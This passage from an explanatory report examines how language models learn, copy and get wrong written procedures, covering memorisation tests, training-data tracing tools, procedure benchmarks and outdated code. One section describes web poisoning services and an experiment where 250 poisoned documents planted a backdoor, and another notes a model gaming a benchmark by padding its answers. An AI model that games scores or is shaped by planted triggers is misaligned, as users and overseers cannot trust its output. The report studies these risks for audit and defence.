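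When Jiang and colleagues trained small models on balanced brackets first, accuracy on a test of finding one item in a long sequence rose from 10% to 98%. After brief training on such data, models of up to 1.3 billion parameters needed only 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss. These findings concern general skill in handling sequences and are not evidence that web instructions improve a model. An auditor who sees "procedural data" in a description of a training set should check whether the term refers to generated sequences like these or to written instructions.

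Cook and colleagues add to the confusion by calling instructions "declarative" data, because they describe a behaviour without demonstrating it. They would call a recipe declarative and reserve "procedural" for the ability to follow it.

### From slopes to recipes

Reasonable evidence suggests that two findings apply to everyday instructions. Models can write a sound procedure without having recently seen the page it came from, as the top row of the exposure table shows. Repeating the page adds little after the first time, at least for the kinds of procedure that Chang and colleagues collected.

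It is much less certain that Ruis and colleagues' results extend to recipes. They studied three kinds of simple mathematics and call for tests of other kinds of reasoning. Simple arithmetic may also be an unusually favourable case. When Li and colleagues gave models hints in the prompt, a general strategy helped more than the relevant facts on elementary arithmetic, but facts helped more on high-school mathematics. This is only indirect evidence, because the models got the hints from the prompt rather than from training.

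A slope calculation also has no arbitrary details, so anyone who knows the formula can apply it to any two points. The nut recipe combines a general method (coat the nuts, heat them and let them cool) with settings, such as cooking times, that a cook could not work out from the method. Those settings resemble facts, and for facts the most influential documents often contained the answer. A plausible guess is that models learn the outline of a procedure from many pages and its settings from the few that state them. The model's attempt at the nut recipe fits this guess, since it had the right outline and no cooking times. But this is a single example, and the model may have learned the times and left them out.

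Chang and colleagues also filtered out long and product-specific procedures, so their collection probably leans towards tasks that many websites explain, rather than rare ones. When only one page describes a method, the first and tenth appearances of that page might both matter far more than they did in this study.

Researchers could use influence functions to test the guess about details by scoring the words of a recipe that state a time or temperature separately from the words that describe the actions. If the guess is right, a few pages that give the same settings should dominate the scores for times and temperatures, while the scores for actions should be spread over many kinds of recipes.

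## When a model repeats a procedure, and how to trace it

A model that writes out a recipe may copy a page word for word, paraphrase it, or combine parts of several pages. A reader can cook from any of these, but copying is by far the easiest for an auditor to trace, because the fastest tracing tool searches for identical wording.

### Three kinds of reproduction

The table shows one step of the nut recipe as a web page might give it, followed by three invented answers from a model.

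| | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page | Cover and cook on high for 15 minutes, then remove the lid, turn the heat down to low and cook for two to three hours, stirring now and then, until the glaze is crisp. |
| Word for word | Cover and cook on high for 15 minutes, then remove the lid, turn the heat down to low and cook for two to three hours, stirring now and then, until the glaze is crisp. |
| Paraphrased | Leave the lid on for a quarter of an hour at the high setting. After that, take it off and continue at the low one for another two or three hours, giving the nuts an occasional stir, until the coating hardens. |
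| Recombined | Toss the nuts in whisked egg white and sugar. Cover and cook on high for 15 minutes, then cook uncovered on low, stirring every 20 minutes, until dry. |

The paraphrase keeps every setting but never shares more than two consecutive words with the page. The recombined answer takes the 15 minutes on high from this page, the egg white from a recipe for oven-roasted nuts, and the stirring interval from a third page. Nobody could tell from the text alone whether the model had combined these pages or worked out the recipe from general knowledge of cooking.

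Even when a model repeats a procedure word for word, it may be drawing on several pages. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes evidence that models piece together what they memorize from partly overlapping texts, or "fuzzy duplicates". Popular recipes probably have many of these, since people repost them with small changes.

A model may also retain the meaning of a page without its wording. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, includes a test for this. The researchers put one of two paraphrases into the training data and checked which one the trained model gave a higher probability. A model that had kept only the meaning should favour the paraphrase it was trained on no more often than chance.

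### Copying or good guessing

The usual test of memorisation dates from the early 2020s. Researchers split a passage from the training data in two, give the model the first part, and have it generate the most probable token at each step. If it produces the second part exactly, they count the passage as memorised.

A model can pass this test by predicting the text well, without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent copying. When they required 50 matching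 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the two groups were much easier to tell apart.

Recipe steps are often short and formulaic, so any competent model can guess how "stirring occasionally until" continues. A ten-token match in a recipe may therefore be even weaker evidence than one in an encyclopedia, although Cooper and colleagues did not test recipes.

They call a passage extractably memorised if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives comparable text from outside the training data, and a user would be almost certain to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts.

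The second condition matters because chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If one sample reproduces a passage with probability $p$, and the samples are independent, then $n$ samples reproduce it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is about 63%. An auditor who sampled only once would miss it 99 times out of 100. The formula also gives the number of samples needed to reach a chosen probability, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out. For a 95% chance of seeing this passage, the auditor needs 299 samples.

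Someone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate $p$ without sampling by multiplying together the probability of each token in the passage. The product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. In the repetition experiment, Olmo 3 7B reached a perplexity of 1.4 on pages it had been trained on ten times, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.71 per token. At that average, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage is about one in 20 million. For the 32B model, with a perplexity of 1.2, it is about one in 9,000. These are rough estimates, because some stretches of a page are far more predictable than others, and a user who always takes the most probable token might get the text at the first attempt. Still, a model can predict a page very well and almost never recite it when sampling at random.

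Cooper and colleagues found a similar gap in whole books. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, and compared each with a later book by the same author. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book exactly within 100,000 samples per passage. Allowing up to five token edits in each 50-token passage raised this to 18.7%. The model had memorised 31.3% of another book, *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost nothing of a third, *Killer Instinct*. A text's presence in the training data is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model can recite it.

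### What makes copying more likely

According to *FictionalQA* (2025), repetition in the training data is the best-supported cause, and larger models need fewer repetitions. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), after a book passage had appeared 128 times, a model given 100 tokens of it had a 71% chance of producing the next 32 exactly. At least one of three samples would do so about 98% of the time.

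The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier findings that models seldom memorise text with few duplicates. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large models can memorise text from a single exposure. Both can be true if this happens only occasionally. A model is thus less likely to repeat a procedure from one obscure page word for word than a popular recipe, but an auditor cannot rule out that it will.

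Larger models also memorise more. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the same 33.6 billion tokens. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of documents and counted how many it continued with the exact next 25.

| Parameters | Openings completed exactly |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 76,648 |
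| 774 million | 116,270 |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 |

Each doubling in size added roughly 30,000 to 35,000 openings. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds a similar pattern in several families of open models: the memorisation rate rises by about the same amount each time size is multiplied by a given factor. But the rate differs a good deal between families, and more capable models do not always have higher rates, so size alone is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers.

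Longer prompts also make exact copying more likely, though the evidence is older. The survey just mentioned cites a 2023 study in which the chance of exact reproduction rose by orders of magnitude as sequences grew from 50 to 950 tokens. This may be because a longer extract gives the model more clues to which page it comes from. Someone who asks how to glaze nuts supplies none of the original wording, so these tests probably overstate how often ordinary users receive a copied page. A determined user who pastes in half a page might obtain more than the tests did.

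### Searching trillions of tokens for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares a model's answer with all of the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, this data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including the midtraining and post-training data. Whoever runs the tool must have the model's training data, so outside auditors can use it only on fully open models.

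The search is fast because the index is built in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every token position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Passages that begin with the same words are therefore next to each other in the list. Finding a phrase takes about 40 steps, each of which halves the part of the list left to search.

When a user asks for a trace, the program goes through five steps.

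1. It finds the longest stretch of text, starting at each token of the answer, that also occurs in the corpus. To do this it looks up the whole remainder of the answer. The remainder will rarely be there in full, but the entries on either side of where it would belong share the longest possible opening with it. The program discards matches that lie inside longer ones, and no match may run past the end of a sentence or line.
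2. It keeps the matches least likely to arise by chance. For each match, it multiplies together how common each token is in the corpus, and it prefers low results, which favour long phrases and rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
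5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document's words fit a query. The query here is the user's question plus the model's answer. The matching text then appears highlighted, in stronger colours where the documents are more relevant.

In a trial on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. The machine had 64 virtual CPUs, 40 terabytes of fast disks and no GPUs.

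The documents were often only loosely related to the answer. GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant that the document was on the right topic. The top document, which users saw first, averaged 1.82. Of these top documents, 63% scored at least 2, and the rest shared a phrase with the answer but were about something else or too general. One human expert gave the top documents from an earlier version an average of 1.90, compared with GPT-4o's 1.73, so the automated scores are probably not too generous.

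Because of the rule about sentence endings, a copied eight-step recipe shows up as a series of short matches rather than one long one, and the tracing method's second step may discard some of them. An auditor should therefore look for a document that matches many steps of the answer, since a single matching sentence about stirring is weak evidence.

### Tracing by influence

Matching words cannot identify a page that the model paraphrased. Tracing by gradients might, because influence scores do not depend on shared wording. The slope study computed these scores for only a sample of the training data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) covered an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, on which they had trained an eight-billion-parameter model.

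Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of every passage to 65,536 numbers and stores them. It scales all gradients to the same length, so that long passages don't dominate, and gives less weight to what questions of the same type have in common. It then ranks passages by how closely their gradients align with the answer's gradient. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, the gradients for OLMo 2's training data would take up about 750 terabytes.

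The researchers tested it on 5,415 simple facts, such as which country a college is in. They compared it with BM25, which only matches words.

| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten (%) | 84.5 | 51.5 |
| Gain in the answer's probability after one training step on a retrieved passage (percentage points) | 0.83 | 2.11 |

Word search was better at finding pages that state the fact, while gradients were better at finding pages that move the model towards the answer. These were often different pages. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam, presumably because the model's answer was a guess based on the name. Some results were unrelated to the question, such as a page about a gaming podcast for a question on where Cadillac was founded.

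Later methods need less storage and time, but have mostly been tested on smaller collections. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores each compressed table of gradients as two short lists whose product approximates it. The version used in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. For Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF cut storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes compared with an earlier method, and the time for 1,000 queries from 13 minutes to 36 seconds, with slightly worse results. It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but Li, Le and colleagues leave tests on full pretraining data to future work. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), which covers OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, also uses fine-tuning data.

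Faster methods are also less accurate. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that takes little compute to retrain, Li, Le and colleagues compared each method's predictions with what happened when they retrained the model on parts of the data. EK-FAC, the approximation used in the slope study, had a correlation of 0.39 with the real effects but took 20 hours. LoRIF reached 0.34 in under five minutes, or 0.21 in 26 seconds. All of these correlations are low enough that a method's ranking could easily be wrong.

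Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work in the opposite direction. They briefly train the model towards its own answer and away from it, then see which training texts it predicts better or worse. They present this as a way to trace style as well as facts.

### Paraphrased steps

None of these evaluations tested paraphrased instructions separately, so we can only partly guess how well the methods trace them. For the paraphrase in the table above, OLMoTrace would find little except stock phrases that occur on thousands of pages. Gradient-based methods could link the paraphrase to the right page, but recent evidence gives us reason to doubt that they would.

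In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the answers to five sets of test questions in seven formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data. They measured how closely the gradients aligned, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Alignment was about 0.4 between different question sets with similar answer formats, but about zero when the same questions had different kinds of format. The pattern held throughout training and in models of several sizes from several makers.

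If this carries over to recipes, tracing a numbered list of steps for glazing nuts could turn up numbered lists about plumbing sooner than a blog post about the same nuts. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a gradient search based on harmful examples mostly returned lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. That should worry anyone who hopes to trace hazardous procedures this way. However, they measured gradients for short answers to test questions, and describe the influence of pretraining documents on longer text as a separate matter. The slope study did find pages that taught the right method, although layout also affected its scores.

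If a model paraphrases the steps, an ordinary search by words or meaning is probably the better place to start. A paraphrase usually keeps the names of ingredients and equipment, so a search for those would find slow-cooker recipes for a person to read. The search would show which pages contain the procedure, but not which ones the model learned from.

### "This page matches, so the model learned it here"

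Finding a matching page does not show that the model learned the procedure from it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, since their tool finds shared text and does not test for causes. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition problem, and the line in which it calculated 10!/(4!(10−4)!) = 210 appeared word for word in the post-training data. But any model that can do the calculation would write much the same line.

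A long match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the matching page may be one of many copies. OLMoTrace shows at most ten documents per match, so a recipe on 500 websites would appear to have ten sources, picked at random. Deleting those ten from the training data would change very little, because 490 copies would remain.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that deleting exact copies of a text may not stop a model from completing it. They removed every exact copy of the 50-token openings that their models could complete, then trained new models from scratch on the remaining data. The new models still completed up to 40% of the openings word for word, and the researchers found near-copies in the remaining data for every such opening they checked. When they also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with an opening, models could still complete about 1% of the openings,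 which were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

The same experiment shows that failing to find a match in the training data does not prove that a model's output is original. The researchers also fine-tuned models on copies of recent texts with about half of the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce the original, though no copy contained a long stretch of it. They conclude that shared word sequences are an unreliable guide to whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that training on near-copies is, for practical purposes, training on the text. The two groups disagree about terminology, but a search for exact wording would have missed the source either way.

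OLMoTrace highlights only the rarest matches, so text without a highlight may still occur in the corpus. It could also miss a recipe that the model translated from another language, because the translation would share hardly any wording with its source.

Only retraining the model without the page and its near-copies would establish whether it learned the procedure from them, and that is practical only for small models. An unusual detail that appears in both the page and the model's output is a clue that is easier to check. If one page tells the cook to stir every 17 minutes and the model gives the same instruction, that match is much stronger evidence than a lot of shared phrases about melted butter. The auditor should then search for other pages with the same detail, and measure the probability the model assigns to similar recipes published after its training data ended.

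## How models get procedures wrong

A procedure can be wrong even when the web page behind it can be found. A model can leave out a step from a correct page, or accurately repeat a page that is outdated, written for another country or false. A search of the corpus could find the bad page, but it would not reveal the missing step, because that error is only in the model's answer.

### A test of 7,000 procedures

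Chang and colleagues drew the How2Bench test from their collection. It contains 500 procedures from each of 14 topics, including food, law, health, religion and industrial work. The model gets the goal and a list of materials, and must write exactly as many steps as the original procedure has. Each step must be a short sentence with one main action.

In How2Score, the marking method, the automated judge compares each answer with the original and lists any critical failures. A critical failure is a departure from the original, such as an omission, an extra action, a contradiction or severe vagueness, that would prevent someone from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. An answer with even one critical failure fails, and the score is the percentage of answers with none. Refusals also count as failures, so GPT 5 lost credit for declining to give the DNA-copying method.

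People found these judgments difficult at first. In pilot rounds, some annotators marked every difference from the original as critical, while others missed plain failures in fluent text. Chang and colleagues improved the training materials, chose the three people who did best on a short test, and had them label 200 procedures. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

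Here $D_o$ is the disagreement among annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha rose from 0.273 in the pilots to 0.593. If about half of the procedures had a critical failure, an alpha of 0.593 means that any two annotators disagreed on roughly one procedure in five. Alpha was only 0.307 when annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred.

Marking all 7,000 answers with GPT 5 costs about $15. To make the test cheaper and repeatable, Chang and colleagues trained an open eight-billion-parameter judge on about 73,000 of GPT 5's verdicts. The small judge's verdicts matched the annotators' majority verdict on 80.5% of the 200 procedures, compared with 83.0% for GPT 5. Individual annotators agreed with the other annotators 85% to 88% of the time.

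The small judge passed about a fifth of the procedures that people had marked as failures. If it passed every kind of bad answer at that rate, even a useless model would score around 20%. But a one-billion-parameter model near the start of its training scored 0.06%, so the judge evidently catches obvious failures. The failures it misses are mostly plausible ones, which users are likely to miss as well.

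The annotators were not specialists, and Chang and colleagues kept procedures that require specialist knowledge out of the 200. The 80.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge marks laboratory or industrial procedures, which matter more in a safety audit than recipes do.

### Scores, and what lowers them

The table shows the scores of seven models from 2025. Its last column shows how each additional step changes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

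| Model | Procedures without a critical failure (%) | Odds multiplied by, per extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3 | 0.737 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 43.2 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.0 | 0.765 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1 | 0.795 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 64.3 | 0.813 |
| GPT 5 | 68.0 | 0.846 |

The last column comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature of a procedure while holding the others constant:

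$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n + \beta_2 r + \beta_3 \ell + \gamma_t$$

In this equation, $p$ is the probability that an answer has no critical failure, $n$ is the number of steps, $r$ is the number of tools and materials, $\ell$ is the answer's length as a percentage of the original's, and $\gamma_t$ is an adjustment for the topic. Each extra step multiplies the odds of having no critical failure by $e^{\beta_1}$.

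Suppose GPT 5 succeeds on 80% of the five-step procedures in some topic, or odds of 4 to 1. Each additional step multiplies the odds by 0.846, so at fifteen steps they fall to 4 × 0.846¹⁰ = 0.75, a success rate of about 43%. Olmo 3 7B would drop to about 20% from the same starting point. Longer procedures give a model more chances to make a mistake, and they may also describe harder tasks. The regression cannot separate these causes, because the test always requires the same number of steps as the original procedure.

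Performance also varied by subject, with models doing comparatively well on education and food but badly on electronics and industrial work. When allowed to reason before answering, Qwen3 8B scored 59.6% on education and jobs but 25.8% on industrial procedures.

Wordy answers also score higher. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to maximise its How2Bench score without controlling length, its answers grew to about one and a half times their original length and its score rose to 67.0%, almost as high as GPT 5's. The same training with length controlled produced a score of 48.6%. Some of the extra text may have contained useful detail, but Chang and colleagues had already found that padding a procedure could raise its score.

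Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Before that training, the same Qwen model scored 38.5% with the small judge, 32.6% with GPT 5 and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A group of commercial models kept the same ranking under four judges, so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model's instructions would fail in practice.

More recent models score higher, but on an easier test. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition of critical failure to 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, wrote valid steps for 92.1% of them. Qwen3 32B scored 73.8% on this test, against 46.0% on How2Bench, so the difference between the tests probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT 5. The wikiHow procedures are relatively short and mostly cover everyday tasks, and a different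 judge marked the answers.

### The missing 30 days

The earlier example of selling a share in a jointly owned flat shows how a critical failure can be easy to miss in well-written text. The original procedure has five steps. The seller writes a notice with the conditions of sale, has a notary turn it into a formal document, sends it to every co-owner and keeps the receipts, waits 30 days, and then sells the share.

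Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote five steps: a notary drafts the notice, the seller posts it and keeps the receipt, the notary prepares the sale agreement, the seller signs it, and the notary hands over the registered documents. The judge listed two failures, which both come from the same missing step. The procedure left out the wait, and the sale went ahead without any check that the co-owners had had their chance to buy.

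Gemini's version gives a seller no reason to ask about a wait. It has the required number of steps, and the last one, collecting the paperwork, makes the process look finished. The two versions that passed also omitted the 30-day figure, but Claude 4.5 Opus's mentioned a statutory waiting period and GPT 5's mentioned a response period and a deadline, so a reader would know what to look up.

The original in this example also has a weakness, because rules on selling property differ between countries and neither the goal nor the steps name one. A seller in a country with different rules could follow the original exactly and still wait too long, too briefly or for no reason. An answer can therefore pass the test and be wrong for the person who asked.

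### Omissions, wrong values and wrong order

Chang and colleagues read a small number of failed answers and found missing actions, missing times or quantities, wrong values, unsafe or invalid actions, and steps that contradicted each other. They give no counts, so it is unclear which error is most common.

In one of Rahmani and colleagues' examples, the goal is to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour. In the original procedure, the cook replaces two tablespoons of each cup of flour with cornstarch and sifts the mixture five times. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B generated instructions to sift the flour repeatedly and store it in an airtight container. They omitted the cornstarch, so the cook would still have all-purpose flour. In another example, the user wanted to blur the background of a video call, and the same model generated instructions for replacing the background with a picture.

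Chang and colleagues give an example of contradictory instructions, which tell the reader to cut a board into five equal pieces and later to arrange the pieces by size. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing woodwork. A careful cook might notice that a recipe gives no cooking time. A wrong cooking time is harder to catch because the answer looks complete and only someone who already knows the recipe would question it.

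To find out which skills are weak, Rahmani and colleagues turned the wikiHow procedures into separate tests. In one, the model sees a procedure with a gap and chooses the missing step from four candidates. In another, the model has to find a step that was swapped for a similar one from a different procedure in the same category. In a third, the model has to put shuffled steps back in their original order. The table compares the results with how often each model wrote a valid procedure from scratch.

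| Model | Chose the missing step (%) | Found the wrong step (%) | Restored the order (%) | Wrote a valid procedure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.5 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 53.6 |

The second column of results covers steps that would be sensible in a related task but are wrong in the one given. Even the best model missed the wrong step more than a quarter of the time, so asking a model to check a set of instructions is an unreliable safeguard against this kind of mistake. Gemini 3 Flash did better on longer procedures, finding the wrong step in 68.5% of those with four steps and 80.3% of those with nine or more, presumably because the extra steps make the odd one out easier to see.

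Restoring the order of steps became much harder as procedures got longer. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 86.8% of two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more. Both rates are far better than guessing, which would work half the time for two steps and about once in 363,000 attempts for nine. The test accepts only the original order, even when another would work. In a Bolivian stew recipe from How2Bench, for example, the cook boils potatoes in one pan and corn in another, and either can come first. The results therefore probably overstate how often a model's sequence would fail in practice.

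### What the original text cannot settle

A judge that compares an answer with a reference text from a web page can detect differences between them, but it can't check whether the reference is right. If the reference contains an error, the judge may pass an answer that repeats the error and fail one that corrects it.

Such errors may be more common than GPT-4.1's approval of 96.6% of How2Bench's originals suggests. When Rahmani and colleagues asked three people to check each of 200 wikiHow procedures that GPT-4.1 had filtered and tidied, a majority approved only 81.5%, even though subject experts had co-authored nearly all of the underlying articles. The two collections differ, and the tidying may have introduced some of the flaws, but treating either set of originals as an answer key would be unwise.

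Comparing texts cannot verify whether some procedures achieve their goals. One How2Bench procedure is meant to prevent leg ulcers through a daily routine of compression stockings, exercise, lotion and antiseptic ointment. The judge can check that an answer includes the stockings, but whether the routine prevents ulcers is a medical question. Another procedure covers how to interpret a horoscope, and a model that reproduces its steps correctly gets the same credit as one that explains how to service a turnstile.

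The original turnstile procedure begins by cutting off the power. A technician who skips that step might still clean and oil the turnstile, but get an electric shock. Chang and colleagues include unsafe actions among the failures they found, but their definition depends mainly on whether the reader would reach the goal, so a judge could reasonably pass an answer that reaches it dangerously. They describe How2Score as a proxy that cannot replace expert review where safety matters.

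### Steps that have gone out of date

How2Bench reveals little about outdated instructions, since Chang and colleagues filtered out procedures tied to named products or software menus, partly because these change over time. The best evidence on outdated steps comes from programming, where the maintainers of a library (a collection of ready-made functions) announce which functions they plan to withdraw, calling them deprecated. Deprecated functions may keep working for years or stop working in the next release.

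*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that models learn from code written for many versions of the same library. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls. The public code that models train on therefore contains many deprecated calls, often with nothing to indicate that a better alternative exists.

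*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of calls were deprecated. The rate for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, was 37.4%. These studies do not cover the latest models, which may do better, especially when they can run their code and read the warnings.

A newer function can be just as wrong as an old one if the user has an old version of the library. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that leading models solved only 48% to 51% of the problems in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of writing code for a particular library version. One problem requires a mathematical function that newer versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, provide in the torch.special module. Users of older versions have to use the equivalent from another library, SciPy. A coding assistant with web search still failed this problem, because it needed an instruction that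 was correct for the user's version.

Errors in generated code resemble those in recipes. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that choose a function that doesn't do what the programmer intended, leave out a necessary setting, or call a function that does not exist. Code that calls an invented function will usually fail, but code that calls the wrong function may run without any error message.

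Insecure code is harder to notice because it often does what the user asked. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, generated for high-risk scenarios had security vulnerabilities. That figure is too old to describe current assistants, but a test that checks only whether a program produces the right output will still pass a program that also lets an attacker in.

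Programmers can correct outdated calls in several ways. They can give the model current documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* says this has improved success by up to 13.5% on unfamiliar Rust functions, but a model does not always follow documentation that conflicts with its training. Programmers can also run a program that replaces known deprecated calls after the model writes them, and *GitChameleon 2.0* describes high success rates for this. Further training can also make a model less likely to produce the old calls, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* finds that one method does this while preserving most of the model's other abilities.

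The replacement program depends on a list that pairs each old call with a new one. Few everyday subjects have a comparable list. An auditor looking for outdated advice on selling a flat would need each country's current law and would have to work out which country each web page was about.

Rahmani and colleagues give a rough indication of how models handle newer everyday instructions. They collected 214 wikiHow procedures created in 2026, after most of the models they tested had come out. After they matched the new and old sets by category and length, the average share of valid procedures was 16.2 points lower on the new set. Scores for choosing a missing step or finding a wrong one fell by less than a point. Perhaps the models could recognise sensible steps for new tasks but knew too little to write them. The new set could also be harder, and Rahmani and colleagues say their comparison does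 not rule out that the models had memorised the older articles.

### False and planted instructions

Some web instructions were wrong when they were published. Chang and colleagues removed nonsensical procedures from their collection, including "How to fail an exam". People also publish false material on purpose, hoping that AI developers will train on it.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied two kinds of tool that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. A tarpit traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. A poisoning service supplies text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from one such service, Poison Fountain. Three people examined 322 of them and found at least one defect in 68.0%, such as a made-up fact, a misused function or broken logic. In one example,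 the code saves an empty value when data is present and tries to save the data when there is none.

Developers have published the filtering steps they use to clean training data. The steps used for StarCoder2, an open code model, passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Filtering barely changed the share of defective code, which was 66.5% before and 65.2% after. The steps check whether a file looks like code, but not whether the code is correct.

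The share of Poison Fountain's text that survived filtering varied more, from 0.1% to 50.8% across three sets of filters. None of the filters rejected text for being false. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

Some of this material has reached the collections that developers draw on. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites running such tools, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in part of FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes, which strings together phrases that often appear together. The page is evidence that trap pages can get through FineWeb's filters, but it would not teach anyone a false procedure because its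 text is gibberish, such as a description of the Red Sox, a baseball team, playing the Dutch.

Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents in pretraining gave models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to a particular trigger. The same number of false recipes might not be enough to make a model recommend the wrong cooking time, because they would have to compete with every correct recipe for the same dish. The documents in a backdoor attack face little competition, since they all link the same trigger to the same response and ordinary text rarely contains the trigger. A false procedure on a subject that few pages cover might face much less competition than a false recipe, but the experiment does not test this.

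Poison Fountain's errors are also spread over many subjects, so they may not reinforce one another. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on its output, and it is unknown whether it does any damage. Faulty code would also have to reach the repositories that developers collect code from, though at least one tool already uploads it there automatically.

False instructions are difficult to find in a corpus. Poison Fountain generates a new response to every request, so an auditor who has one faulty document cannot find the others by searching for its text. Checking each document for errors is slow, and language models cannot yet reliably replace people at this task. Three human annotators agreed almost perfectly on which Poison Fountain documents were defective (kappa 0.92), but six language models that followed the same criteria agreed with them far less (kappa 0.16 to 0.57).

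## What makes a procedure hazardous

A missing step can ruin a recipe, and it can also ruin instructions for a weapon. So a dangerous page in the training data does not by itself show that a model will help anyone do harm. The argument that it will depends on four premises:

1. The model can state the procedure.
2. The statement is complete and correct.
3. A person without training can carry it out.
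4. That person could not have done as well without the model.

The last premise is about uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. Researchers express uplift as a difference or a ratio, and the two can leave very different impressions. If a model raises someone's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the ratio is 3 but the difference is 0.02 percentage points. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

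### Can the model state it?

Models can probably state many hazardous procedures when no safeguards stop them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people with little relevant training wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with help from a model that its developer had not yet released. Experts judged whether the instruction in the model-assisted plans matched that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The share that did ranged from 19% for biological plans to 69% for chemical ones.

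Participants wrote those plans, so the ratings reflect their work as well as the model's. On a second measure, at least 96% of cases in every field contained scientific instructions. But a conversation counted if one of the model's answers contained both a word like "steps" and a word like "gram", so a recipe for glazed nuts could easily qualify.
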